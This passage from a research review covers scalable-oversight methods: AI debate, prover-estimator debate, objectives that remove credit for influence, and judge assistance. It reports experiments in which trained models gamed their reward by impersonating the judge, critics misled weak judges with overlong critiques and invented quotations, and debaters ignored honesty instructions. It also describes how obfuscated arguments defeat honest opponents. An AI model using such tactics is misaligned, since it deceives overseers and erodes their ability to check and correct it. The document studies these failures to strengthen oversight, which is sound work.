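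People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the study used only four mysteries, and the truthful side always went first in the same two. Those two may have been easier.

### Training systems to win debates

In all these experiments, researchers told models that were already trained to argue. Training models to win debates is a harder test, because a model rewarded for winning can learn the weaknesses of a particular judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that such training made judges more accurate on the kind of reading questions that Khan and colleagues used.

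In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play two roles. The solver answered a mathematics problem, and the critic argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model then judged the exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

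Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

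The gain at the peak is small. The stability matters more, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

However, in early trials the critic won almost every debate by swaying the judge with very long critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, and they think debate training without such restrictions teaches the critic to fool the judge by default. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Although the solver used its replies partly to emphasize its points in capital letters, letting it reply made the judge more reliable.

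No humans judged these debates, and every question had a right answer. The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Arguments too long to check

The prime-counting example works because the opponent can tell which half is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described what happens when the opponent can't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that they had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions. The dishonest side could sometimes build a long, complicated argument that the honest side couldn't rebut briefly. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

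Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and finding one could take longer than any computer has. A dishonest system says the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. The honest system knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If it has to choose one to attack, it will almost certainly choose a true one and lose.

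The judge can't believe an opponent merely for saying there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say this about a sound argument. In this example, the honest system could explain the quick test instead. On harder questions, the judge may not understand the honest system's real reason for doubting the claim.

One earlier answer was to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) showed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater could then win with a realistic amount of computing. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a complete argument can be far too long for any AI to write.

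Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed giving the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

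The prover now has to find the mistake. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, which is consistent with exactly one being false. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong, so it loses.

The same method would reject this argument even if the number were prime. The conclusion needs all 1,000 claims to be true, so lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% undermines it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly affect the conclusion. Their example is a programmer who supplies many tests, which together are good evidence that the code works even if no single test is conclusive.

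They prove that an honest prover can win given a stable argument, and that an honest estimator with about as much computing power as its opponent wins on average against a false claim, whether or not the argument for it is stable. Without stable arguments, the method is therefore less useful but not less safe, because it rejects some true claims rather than accepting false ones. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version defines stability by how likely each claim is on its own, not by how likely it is given the others.

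This is a mathematical result rather than an experiment on people, and it assumes that people answer small questions correctly. If they reliably get some of these wrong, a dishonest system can steer the debate towards those questions. Prover-estimator debate therefore doesn't protect the judge from a short, persuasive argument, although it does address her inability to follow a long one.

### Objectives that give no credit for influence

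Debate leaves both systems with a reason to influence the judge. Two proposals from 2022 are meant to remove that reason. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggested marking some parts of the world, such as a person's opinions, as "delicate", and counting only the reward that an action would have earned in training if it hadn't changed those parts. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggested predicting how a recommender system would change its users' preferences, and penalising changes beyond what would have happened naturally.

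Suppose a news app can show a reader one of two articles. The first would get 5 clicks. The second would get 4 clicks now and make the reader angrier, which would lead to 3 more clicks tomorrow. Under ordinary training, the second article scores higher, by 7 to 5. Farquhar and colleagues' objective excludes the 3 clicks that depend on the reader's anger, so the first article scores higher, by 5 to 4. Carroll and colleagues' objective counts all 7 clicks but subtracts a penalty for the change in the reader, so the second article scores lower than the first if the penalty is greater than 2.

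Both methods protect against a system that changes people because it benefits from the change. They don't prevent accidental influence, since the first article might make the reader angry too. They also need a good prediction of how people would have changed without the system, and they can discourage influence people would welcome, such as helping a reader develop an interest in science. Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, and neither team tested its method on real ones.

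These objectives work better for preferences than for beliefs. A model that reports a serious bug is supposed to change what the reviewer believes, and her rating depends on that change. If training ignored every effect that passes through her beliefs, the model could no longer learn from her rating. But a developer could let a model inform a board about the risks of a release without rewarding the model for making the board more willing to accept them. Separating the two effects in a single conversation would be difficult.

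### Honesty training

Honesty training protects against false statements, but not against true statements selected to mislead. Raters may also approve less of a model trained this way, because they often like confident or agreeable answers. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 study, AI agents made models more honest on benchmarks, but the study didn't measure the effect on people. The closest evidence on people comes from Costello and colleagues, who found that instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories.

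An instruction like this may not survive training that rewards winning. In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, while others were told to make the strongest case against the solver. By the end of training, both groups behaved the same way, rarely conceding and often picking at the wording of the problem. Solvers told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore their instructions, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. So a developer who wants honest debaters has to reward honesty in training.

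### Help for the judge

The judge can also get help from an AI system that isn't trying to win. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These participants did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than people without it.

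Helping a judge gets harder as the AI improves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it difficult to help judges who already see the output of a system that is right most of the time. One reason is that accepting every answer already gives high accuracy. If a system is right in 90% of cases, so is a judge who accepts everything. Suppose help lets her catch half of the mistakes but also leads her to reject 6% of the correct answers. She is then right in 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 90% of cases, which is no improvement. This could still be a good trade for safety, because she now stops half of the dangerous mistakes, though somebody has to redo some good work.

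More judges can help too. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote of several people's verdicts, accuracy after the debate was 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident people raised it to 65.3%. These figures come from reanalysing existing answers, not from a separate experiment. Discussion among people after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion between a person and two AI models made no clear difference either.

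A panel of identical AI judges can talk a correct member out of its answer more easily than an incorrect one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in being right gave in to the others 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was alone in being wrong. When the panel used different models, the judge who was alone in being wrong was more likely to change its answer.

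Checklists cost much less than extra judges. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide, as some researchers recommend for courts. They haven't tested this on debates, but two of their findings make it plausible that it would help. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The 30% who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical tactic chose that side 48% of the time instead of 63%. Both are correlations, and the participants who noticed these things may have been more careful readers.

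### Limits on length and speed

A developer can also limit how much a system writes and how fast, so that it doesn't make more claims than people have time to check. This measure has the most direct evidence from human participants. In the British experiments, such limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters. The DeepMind researchers needed a similar limit to keep the critic from dominating the debate, although their judge was an AI.

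Some true objections take more space to explain than a length limit allows. Kenton and colleagues say that their limits kept the critic from properly explaining subtle errors, even where more detail could have helped the judge. A developer could let a system write more when the judge asks for it, but the poor results of consultancy suggest that her questions can also give the system more chances to persuade her.

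Short messages can also mislead. The critic that fooled the weaker judge with invented quotations was working under a word limit. An invented quotation can be as short as a real one, so the judge still needs a way to check quotations that doesn't depend on either system.
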